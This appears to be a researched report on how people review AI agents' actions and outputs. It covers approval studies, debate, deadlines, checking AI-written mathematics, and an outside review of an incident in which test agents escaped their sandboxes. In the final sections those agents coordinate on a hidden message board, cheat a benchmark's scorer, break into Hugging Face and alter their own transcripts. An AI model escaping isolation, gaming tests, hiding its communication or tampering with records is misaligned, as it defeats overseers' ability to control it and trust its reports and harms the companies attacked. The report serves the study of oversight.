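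In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied requests that look harmless on their own. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer has to know what happened earlier to see the problem. Eighty volunteers each used one of four displays to make 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

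| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| User's instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising the same information better may have helped too, but the adjusted difference between the last two displays was a 7.9-point reduction, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Hossain and colleagues hadn't registered their analysis in advance and call it exploratory. The clearer display made no difference to violations that depended on a chain of several steps, and people approved 7 of 30 with either display. Even in the best condition, reviewers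 let through about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

Yan tested whether people supervise an agent better when they set rules beforehand. In a preregistered experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, an AI model approved some actions and passed the rest to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the request. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money.

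The people who wrote their own rules gave the weakest protection, approving 66.8% of the overreaching requests they saw, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided everything and 46.1% in the group with AI screening. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and they usually said yes when asked. Yan doesn't identify the cause. The groups differed in several ways, and some participants joined the third group in a later, non-random round of recruitment.

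Some of these approvals may reflect a different standard rather than carelessness. For example, 88% of the first group allowed the overreaching action of phoning the airport and confirming the flight. Without that action, the approval rates fall to 32% for the every-action group, 40% for the AI-screened group and 61% for the own-rules group. The first group spent an average of 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

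Outside experiments, repeated approval may become a habit. Yu, Jia and colleagues analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes from AI agents in open-source projects (*Habituation at the Gate*, 2026). The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of the reviews. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most.

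Better code could explain part of the rise in approval. The agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period. This is evidence against a general drift towards leniency, but it would also be expected if only the agents had improved. Approval rose much more with a reviewer's experience than with the date, which is stronger evidence that better code was not the only cause. Testing reviewers on code with known defects could settle the matter. If experienced reviewers caught as many defects as newcomers did, their higher approval rate would look justified.

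*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people who keep approving requests may do so out of habit, fatigue or a need to get on with their work, rather than because their trust has grown. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make the action's effect clear. An investigator should therefore not treat a logged approval as evidence that somebody understood the action.

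### AI assistance for human reviewers

People reviewing long records may need help from AI, as METR's investigators did after the Hugging Face incident. How much the AI helps depends largely on whether it gives reviewers evidence or conclusions.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared human raters with an AI checker on 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. The checker searched the web and judged whether each sentence was accurate. It was right 87.7% of the time, while the majority verdict of several human raters was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the checker 60.5%. Using human verdicts for those sentences and the checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

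The researchers then showed different groups of raters different parts of the checker's work on the difficult sentences. Where the checker's verdict was right, search results with quoted evidence raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. Where the verdict was wrong, raters with this evidence scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, so the evidence did no detectable harm. Raters who also saw the checker's reasoning and verdict reached 86% where the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters where it was wrong. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

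With evidence-only help, the combined system reached 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because many raters had done the task before. In a later round, the combined system reached 90.3% with unassisted human raters. By then, evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the checker's verdict and confidence made people less accurate. Assistance that helps new reviewers may therefore not still help them months later.

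People also saw only the sentences the checker was unsure about. At 91.3% accuracy, about 167 of the 1,918 verdicts were wrong, and roughly 125 of these were on sentences that no one examined.

Summaries can speed up a review without making it more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 people, on checking the work of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants used the standard display of steps and summaries. One read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, though the cart held two. On a question about the cost of aquarium passes, ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer.

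The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the third study, people using the display found errors faster, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The display had no meaningful effect on accuracy (0.18 standard deviations), and people who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The study had only 12 participants, so it could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy, but its results don't support using speed or confidence as a sign of a good review.

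People can also ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* cites a 2024 trial with 50 doctors in which those with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

Debate gives reviewers two opposing arguments instead of one recommendation. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. Participants recorded a first verdict, then questioned either two copies of GPT-4o that argued for opposite answers or one copy that argued for a randomly assigned answer. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

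Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while the single adviser barely changed it (61.4% to 60.0%). The adviser's effect depended on whether it was right. Accuracy rose from about 62% to 84% when it argued for the right answer, and fell from about 61% to 37% when it argued for the wrong one. If people responded the same way to an adviser that was right more often, it would have to be right about 70% of the time to match the debate. A very accurate assistant might therefore be more useful than a debate, but a team would first have to measure its accuracy on difficult cases.

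Recording a verdict first did not protect people from bad advice. About half of those who started with the right answer changed their minds after an adviser argued against it. This is a good reason to keep first verdicts on record and have the adjudicator examine every change that followed a machine's argument.

A newer study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), found a larger gain in human judges' accuracy, from 41.3% to 57.6%. On related subtopics, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that difference was far from statistically significant. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. A team replacing human judges with a model can't assume that debate will also improve the model's accuracy.

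Debate is harder to use on ambiguous outputs. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, one side always had the correct answer, so persuading people to pick a side could make them more accurate. When the rules don't settle a case, the same persuasion can lead reviewers to a confident verdict when the right one is "unclear". Debaters can still help if reviewers ask them to identify the missing evidence or the disputed rule and the form lets reviewers record the case as unclear.

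## Reviewing against a deadline or with too few reviewers

Suppose a company's automated judge flags 600 outputs a day, and three reviewers each spend six hours a day reviewing them. Together they have 1,080 minutes, or 1.8 minutes per output. If a careful verdict takes six minutes, they clear 180 outputs a day and leave 420. After 20 working days, the backlog is 8,400 outputs. Keeping up would have taken ten reviewers.

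The company can ask its reviewers to hurry, have them check a random sample, raise the threshold at which the judge flags an output, or extend the deadline. To compare these options, suppose 240 of the day's 600 flagged outputs are bad, and 135 of those are among the 180 with the worst scores. Assume also that reviewers who spend six minutes on each output catch 90% of the bad ones they see and wrongly reject 5% of the good ones, while those who spend 1.8 minutes catch 70% and wrongly reject 15%.

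| Response | Reviewed | Bad outputs caught | Good outputs wrongly rejected | Bad outputs nobody reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurry | 600 | 168 | 54 | 0 |
| Check a random sample | 180 | 65 | 5 | 168 |
| Raise the threshold | 180 | 122 | 2 | 105 |
| Extend the deadline to 3⅓ days | 600 | 216 | 18 | 0 |

Hurrying catches far more bad outputs than sampling, and would still catch more if hurried reviewers noticed only 30% of them. But it also produces 126 wrong verdicts, and nobody knows which. Sampling leaves most of the bad outputs in place but gives a usable estimate of how common they are (39%, plus or minus about 6 points).

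Raising the threshold makes good use of the 180 reviews, but it also makes the problem look solved. The other 420 outputs are no longer flagged, so the queue is empty at the end of the day even though 105 bad outputs have gone through. A company that does this should keep counting the outputs between the old and new thresholds and check a few at random.

Extending the deadline gives the best verdicts on a single batch. It also suits an investigation that turns out to be larger than expected, like Wijk and colleagues' visit to OpenAI, which grew from two days to six. It doesn't help if another 600 outputs arrive every morning, and bad outputs may do harm before anyone reviews them.

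### A better filter

Improving the filter can save more work than moving its threshold. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, consider experts looking for rare valid solutions among many AI-written ones. The number of solutions they must read for each valid one they receive is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) ÷ (p(1 − f))

Here p is the share of solutions that are valid, r is the share of invalid solutions the filter rejects, and f is the share of valid solutions it wrongly rejects. If 5% of solutions are valid, experts without a filter read 20 solutions for each valid one.

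Nie and colleagues' filter, OSVerify, uses one AI component to search a solution for possible errors, first as a whole and then in smaller and smaller pieces. Another component checks whether each proposed error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. On a set of competition problems, with f held to 5%, OSVerify rejected 70.4% of invalid solutions. Asking the same model for repeated verdicts and counting the votes rejected 38.4%. By the formula, experts would read about 7 solutions for each valid one with OSVerify and 13 with voting. On research-level problems, the figures are about 9 and 14.

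The researchers set the cutoffs using problems with known solutions, so on a new kind of problem the filter might discard more than 5% of the valid work. A team would find out only by having experts read some of the rejected solutions.

### What time pressure does to reviewers

The accuracy figures in the table are invented. The experiments that might supply real ones come mainly from medicine and involve people making decisions with AI advice. That task is similar to reviewing flagged outputs, but it usually takes much less time than reading an agent's transcript.

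*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, found that time pressure clearly reduced people's performance when they worked alone, and that the decline was less evident with AI help. Time pressure had no significant effect on how often they abandoned a correct judgment for wrong AI advice, but it seemed to increase the damage when they wrongly relied on the AI. A hurried reviewer with an AI assistant may therefore do better on average and still make worse mistakes when the assistant is wrong.

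When reviewers get their time also matters. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on emergency medicine, cites studies in which people relied more on AI suggestions if they had little time to look at the case before seeing them, and followed them less blindly if they had enough time afterwards. But an experiment cited in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) found that people with more time were more likely to give up their first decision and accept the AI's. Both could be true if extra time helps people tell good advice from bad, though neither establishes that.

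Another experiment cited there found that people under time pressure were faster, and similarly accurate, when they saw the AI's recommendation before deciding rather than afterwards. A team clearing a queue might therefore reasonably not require reviewers to record their own verdict first. The requirement should stay when a team is measuring how often the automated judge is wrong, because that takes verdicts the judge hasn't influenced.

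There is less evidence on workload. The code reviewers Yu and colleagues studied approved more changes as they gained experience, but that finding doesn't isolate the effect of having too much to review at once.

### Preparing for an early stop

A team that might run out of time should shuffle the outputs before it starts and review them in the shuffled order. If it stops after 130 of 600, those 130 are still a random sample. The shop's staff in the earlier example left the longest conversations until last, which halved their estimate of the error rate. Shuffling prevents this only if reviewers can't skip the difficult cases. When time runs out, reviewers should finish the outputs they have open, because those tend to be long. Urgent outputs can go in a separate group that people check first.

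The team also needs a stopping rule that doesn't depend on the results, such as "100 outputs or Friday at 5 p.m., whichever comes first". Suppose an assistant fails 10% of the time and its owner hopes to report a failure rate below 5%. If the owner commits to 100 random checks, the chance of finding a rate that low is about 2%. If the owner instead calculates the rate after every 20 checks and stops as soon as it is below 5%, the chance rises to about 18%.

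Verdicts that may change should be labelled "provisional", with a note of who has checked them and what checks remain. For example, in the February 2026 First Proof challenge, eleven mathematicians set ten unpublished research problems and gave participants a week. Scientific American reported that experts began questioning some credible-looking solutions almost as soon as the official answers came out, and that proper vetting would take days. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, OpenAI first described five of its ten attempts as having a high chance of being correct, then six, with others still under review. Mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of the six, a possibility OpenAI's cautious wording had allowed for.

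The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts how an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems from a list compiled from the work of Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the list, replied that he marks a problem "open" when he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained the solutions. The manager could have learned this by asking Bloom before the announcement.

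The team should list the outputs it did not review and say why. If it reviewed 180 of 600 outputs in random order before running out of time, the other 420 are probably similar to those it reviewed, but if it chose the 180 that were easiest to read, the rest are harder to read.

### Two ways to grade an Olympiad result

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, OpenAI ran its own test under the contest's time limits. Three former medallists graded the proofs independently and gave them 35 points out of 42. Google DeepMind had the IMO's coordinators grade its model's proofs, and they also awarded 35.

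OpenAI announced its result first, but readers had to trust graders it had chosen. The official coordinators had less reason to be generous and were used to marking these problems. The two groups graded different proofs, so the equal scores don't show that OpenAI's panel was as strict. Still, contest problems have known solutions, so a small private panel is less risky for them than for new research.

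The coordinators' official grading also covered only the proofs they received, not how the models arrived at them. Today Headline's *Mathematicians Question AI Performance at International Math Olympiad* quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, who said the organisation could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they used and whether people had helped. The article also notes that models often produce several solutions and submit the best one, which contestants can't do.

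### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. An average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. Human reviewers can't keep up with that pace. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a mathematician quoted in Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), found even the roughly 40-page list of abstracts overwhelming.

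Computers can do part of the checking. In the programming language Lean, a computer verifies every step of a proof. If Lean accepts a complete proof with no extra assumptions, the theorem as written in Lean is established, and nobody needs to recheck the steps. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of main results had a Lean version.

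A person still has to check that the theorem in Lean is the one the mathematicians meant, which is harder than it sounds. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated 50 published theorems into Lean and reviewed the translations. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the translations, which the team confirmed and fixed. In seven more cases, the published paper itself had left out an assumption the theorem needed.

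The written proof may also differ from the one the computer checked. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². They asked the chatbot to write the same argument in Lean, but it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the result, although the written proof was still wrong.

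They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In one place the paper claims a bound that needs four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean result needs five, which makes it weaker. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. A mathematician who wants to build on a step in the paper would still have to check that step.

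Lean can't check whether a result is new, credits earlier work or teaches anyone anything. Mathematicians told NPR (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026) that they believed the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof was correct but had learned little from it.

Reviewers began finding faults in the 722 manuscripts almost at once. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in two others. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts to repair proofs, clarify assumptions or correct citations. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the sign error, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

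Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He considered seven relevant, and only one had been verified in Lean. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects that most of the results are correct or fixable, but that some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. That is not an error rate, because nobody has reported checking all the others, and some of the 17 needed only small changes. An error rate also depends on what counts as an error. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on major problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision. The error rate for those eleven papers is 100% if any nontrivial mistake counts and 0% if only a false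 main conclusion counts.

Checking the most famous results first makes sense because other people will rely on them soonest, but reviewers can't use those checks to estimate the error rate for the rest. Famous results are likely to get more scrutiny before release, and some are produced differently. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that most results came from one fixed procedure, but that two of the most famous, a result on the Riemann zeta function and a proof of a case of the Hodge conjecture, did not. Experts who found both correct would learn almost nothing about the fixed procedure.

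A random sample would be more informative. If each family has one main result, about 216 have no Lean version. Experts could check a random 60 of these, and if they found no serious errors, they could say with 95% confidence that at most about 5% of the 216, or 11 results, were seriously wrong. They should sample families rather than individual manuscripts, since one mistake can spread through a family. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) used a small version of this design on another set of AI proofs. Experts checked all 29 proofs that an automated judge had marked as wrong and found that 26 were. They also checked a random 18 of 371 others. Even if all 18 were correct, the error rate among the 371 could still be about 15%.

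Because OpenAI selected the 722 manuscripts, checking all of them still wouldn't show how often the model's proofs fail. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems its model couldn't solve. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) avoided this selection by giving OpenAI's models 200 conjectures drawn at random from recent papers. The models proposed proofs or counterexamples for 125, and a fresh copy of the same model accepted 84% of those. No experts checked the answers, so 84% isn't a measured accuracy rate. Some counterexamples also violated an unstated condition that the conjecture's authors had probably taken for granted.

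In late October, OpenAI brought in outside scientists to help with its next results. According to Inc. Russia, three specialists are coordinating the review of its claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how quickly computers can solve certain problems. At their request, OpenAI published the proof and a Lean version immediately. It has withheld a 1,147-page proof about the mathematical basis of particle physics, because a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced it is correct before OpenAI releases it. Withholding the proof spares other researchers from sorting through a possibly faulty text, but it means only five people are checking for mistakes, when hundreds might have done so if it were public.

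### Outside testing before a model's release

Outside testers of new AI models work to the developer's launch date. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate new models, compared with several months previously. GPT-4's testers had six months, and one told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. The same month, METR cautioned that OpenAI's o3 might be capable of more than it had seen, because it had tested the model for a relatively short time and with only simple agent software.

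OpenAI defended its short testing window by saying that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Short windows have other advantages. A developer may keep changing a model during a long test, so the testers end up describing a version nobody will use. Some failures appear only when many people use a model, so delaying its release delays both their discovery and the model's benefits. This argument for earlier release is stronger for failures that the developer can correct afterwards than for help with a weapon or a cyberattack, or for a model whose weights (the numbers that define it) anyone can download and keep.

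People still need to read doubtful transcripts when testing is automated. Suppose five testers each read one transcript an hour for six hours a day. In three days they read 90, and in 20 days they read 600. If the model does something dangerous in 1% of runs, they have about a 40% chance of missing it in 90 random transcripts, and less than a 1% chance in 600. The longer window also gives them time to design new tests around anything strange they find. If the launch date can't move, testers can publish a provisional result that lists the tests they didn't finish, and continue testing after the release.

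## A worked case: the outside review of the Hugging Face incident

Three outside researchers reviewed the Hugging Face incident in the summer of 2026. Like testers working to a launch date, they had far more transcripts than they could read in the few days available. They also depended on OpenAI, whose agents had caused the incident, for the dates they could study and the records they saw. Their published account includes a detailed timeline of the review, so outsiders can follow how each of these limits affected the findings.

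The incident began while OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness. Each agent worked in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet and away from other agents. Many of the tasks were impossible. From July 8, about 1,200 agents got around the isolation and used a shared message board, mostly to exchange ways of cheating on the test. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI reports that they got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19 and announced two days later that its models were responsible.

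### What the reviewers agreed to examine

On July 29, OpenAI reached an agreement with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another nonprofit that works on AI safety. Wijk and colleagues would try to answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend them for release, internal use or testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
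3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the benchmark itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

The first six resemble questions that METR had already published for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which might have shifted some blame from the company to the benchmark. The answer was still useful, because ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the required way, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

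The agreement left out three other subjects on METR's list: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. The last was a large omission, because METR had called for independent investigations of root causes after the incident (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). The reviewers also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat.

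These exclusions limited how well the reviewers could answer the questions still in scope. For example, agents on the message board often carried out assignments from other agents. One researcher told the reviewers that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this behavior, but the reviewers couldn't pursue it because training was out of scope. According to OpenAI's own report, the research model's training overlapped with a period when agents were already using an earlier, unintended message board.

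OpenAI also set the dates the review covered, June 26 to July 13. It told the reviewers that it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to an internal software server that day, and July 13 because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. The transcripts supported the end date, but checking the start date was outside the review's scope. The review period left out the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training, which began in May, and their continuing compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

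Even within the official window, the reviewers saw only one transcript from before July 7, so for the first 11 of the 18 days they relied almost entirely on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as July 7 to 13, which fits the evidence the reviewers saw better than the official dates do.

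An event can also fall within the period under review but raise a question the review doesn't cover. On June 27, according to OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity in the research environment. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the software server as a message board, and decided they didn't need to stop the run. Whether that decision was reasonable matters a great deal for understanding how the later attack became possible, but the reviewers couldn't assess it because they had agreed not to judge OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

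The reviewers also had no access to the research model that drove the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident (OpenAI, 2026), and told the reviewers that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The reviewers could read what the agents had written, but they couldn't test an explanation by rerunning the agents under different conditions, such as with only solvable tasks. METR took no payment, though the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

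### Three visits, three sets of records

OpenAI asked the reviewers back twice, and each visit gave them more time or more records.

| Visit | Transcripts | How OpenAI chose them | State of the findings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 200 more | Not yet clear to the reviewers | No confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 or so | Search for signs of intrusion | Better account of the agents' reasoning, but little certainty about how they organised themselves |
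| August 15–16 | 1,196, partly overlapping with the first set (about 1,300 in all) | Search for any use of the main message board | Detailed account of the agents' projects and who led them |

On the first visit, the reviewers also had a reconstructed set of about 150,000 entries from the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI supplied a full copy of about 1.2 million entries, but it arrived late on the last day. They therefore warned in their first report that they couldn't draw confident conclusions, because they didn't know how OpenAI had put the records together or what was missing.

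On August 3, the reviewers sent OpenAI a proposal for a broader set of records that would show whether they had seen all the activity relevant to the attack. They called the proposal optional and were happy to publish sooner with the records they had, as long as they could state clearly what was missing. OpenAI chose the earlier publication, explaining that assembling the complete records would take much longer.

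This was a reasonable compromise for some of the seven questions. One clear transcript is enough to establish that an agent used a stolen password, even if many other transcripts are missing. The compromise was less suitable for the question about collaboration, because an agent that gave orders to hundreds of others might not have been in the selected set, and its messages would have been hard to interpret without its transcript.

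During the second visit, the reviewers worked out approximate times for the agents' actions, decoded many of the files on the message board and began matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them. They also learned that OpenAI had found the 285 transcripts by searching for what it called indicators of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. The indicators included the message board's address, and a later search based on the same address found 1,196 transcripts. Wijk and colleagues don't explain why the earlier search found so few.

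The reviewers warned in the report they submitted on August 7 that they could be missing important events, because a test had suggested that the 285 transcripts held only a minority of the activity related to the attack. On August 12, OpenAI sent back its own version of the test, which gave a similar result, and invited them to analyse a more complete set. The reviewers replied with a list of what they would need in order to check that the new set was complete, and OpenAI provided most of it.

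The new transcripts let the reviewers correct some basic misunderstandings. They had thought "PHASEONE", a word in many of the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was an agent's name. One agent had started the board and shared its notes with a successor, which sent hundreds of assignments to others. The reviewers also hadn't been sure that a name on the board always referred to the same agent. Once they could trace almost any message to its author, they concluded that a name usually did.

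They could now sort messages by project and put the projects in order. This showed that the attack on Hugging Face had grown out of a larger effort to fool the program that scored the test. Transcripts chosen for signs of intrusion were always likely to show more of the attack than of what led up to it.

On the third visit, the reviewers also found that agents had altered parts of their own transcripts. They saw clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the alterations they found were small, obvious tests, though they couldn't rule out subtler ones. Having more records was only part of the reason they found them. An earlier search for deception had missed the alterations, and the reviewers added a dedicated search after they came across some examples.

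The reviewers didn't have time to repeat every earlier analysis on the full set. For example, they checked only 10 to 30 of the first 285 transcripts for signs that agents recognised their behaviour was unintended. They found strong evidence that agents often recognised this, but such a small sample from a selected set can't show what share of the 700 attackers did.

### Testing whether the records were complete

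The reviewers couldn't measure coverage by counting their transcripts, because they didn't know how many relevant ones existed. On the second visit they used the message board instead:

1. They drew 100 messages at random from the board.
2. They identified the ones about the attack on Hugging Face. There were 15.
3. They searched the 285 transcripts for the agents that had written those 15 messages.
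4. They used the share of messages they could trace as an estimate of the share of attack-related activity in the transcripts.

The reviewers left out files because agents had split them into fragments, which made up nearly 90% of the 1.2 million entries. A random sample of all the entries would have been mostly unreadable pieces of a few thousand files.

They identified who wrote 3 of the 15 messages, or 20%. With such a small sample, the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 45%. That still supports their warning, because even the upper end is below half.

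OpenAI then searched more thoroughly for the same 15 messages and traced six of them to their authors. This was 40%, with an interval from about 20% to 64%, so the 15 messages no longer ruled out a majority. To get a firmer answer, OpenAI drew 2,000 random messages and picked out around 300 that were very clearly about the attack. It traced 25% of these to the 285 transcripts, give or take about 5 points. Because its search would have missed some authors, it estimated the true coverage at roughly 30%.

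The rise from three to six shows why the raw percentage tends to understate coverage. A search can fail because the author's transcript is missing or because the searcher overlooks a transcript that is there. If a search finds five-sixths of the authors whose transcripts are present, tracing 25% of the messages implies coverage of 0.25 ÷ 0.833, or 30%. A team can measure this success rate by running the search on messages whose authors it already knows.

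On the third visit, the reviewers drew another 100 messages from July 7 to 13, this time on any subject, and searched the full set of about 1,300 transcripts for their sources. They traced 93 messages to the exact action that produced them and six only to an agent. They could not trace the remaining one. Agents in the set had therefore written at least 99 of the 100 messages, which gives an interval for the overall share of just under 95% to almost 100%. The reviewers' estimate of "well over 95%" is plausible but slightly stronger than the sample alone can justify.

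Some of the agents' transcripts ended early and others had gaps, so the reviewers estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The 93 exact matches are consistent with this estimate, with an interval from about 86% to 97%.

The test works only if the list of messages doesn't depend on which transcripts OpenAI selected. If the reviewers had compiled the list from the 285 transcripts, they could have traced every message they sampled, and the test would have shown 100% coverage when the true figure was about 30%. The board's messages don't have this problem because they were stored whether or not OpenAI later selected the agent's transcript. The reviewers also built a second database of about 110,000 messages from the transcripts. It helped them interpret the messages, but they noted that it couldn't reveal missing transcripts.

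The final test was less independent than the first. OpenAI had found the 1,196 transcripts by searching for use of the board, and the reviewers sampled messages from the same board. An agent that took part in the attack without ever using the board would be missing from both the transcripts and the sample, and the result would still be 99 out of 100. The reviewers did find agents communicating in other places, though their scans suggested this was a small minority of the relevant communication. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages on its server. The reviewers thought this estimate was consistent with what they had seen but didn't investigate it carefully.

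Sampling messages also gives more weight to agents that wrote a lot. The reviewers found about 63,000 messages that weren't files, an average of more than 50 per agent. If another 100 agents had written one message each, their messages would make up 0.16% of the total, and a sample of 100 would miss all of them about 85% of the time. The test was therefore good evidence that little of the conversation was missing, but much weaker evidence that few agents were missing.

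Finally, the list has to be intact. OpenAI copied the board on July 20, after agents had gained control of the servers that hosted it. The reviewers saw agents try to delete or edit messages but saw none succeed, and they thought it unlikely that such changes had materially altered the copy.

### Relying on AI analysts

The reviewers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Three people working 14-hour days for six days have 252 hours between them, enough to read about five million tokens.

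The reviewers therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of reports. They read many messages themselves, but an AI analyst had usually picked out the transcript passages they read. They tried to check the analysts' work, but short passages were hard to understand without much more context, so the reviewers often had to accept an analyst's interpretation.

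The reviewers admit to several errors, some of which they didn't notice for some time. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent-looking description, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the reviewers asked another analyst to recheck the case, it suggested that the earlier analyst might have made the behaviour sound too serious. The search for altered transcripts also missed several cases that the reviewers found in other ways.

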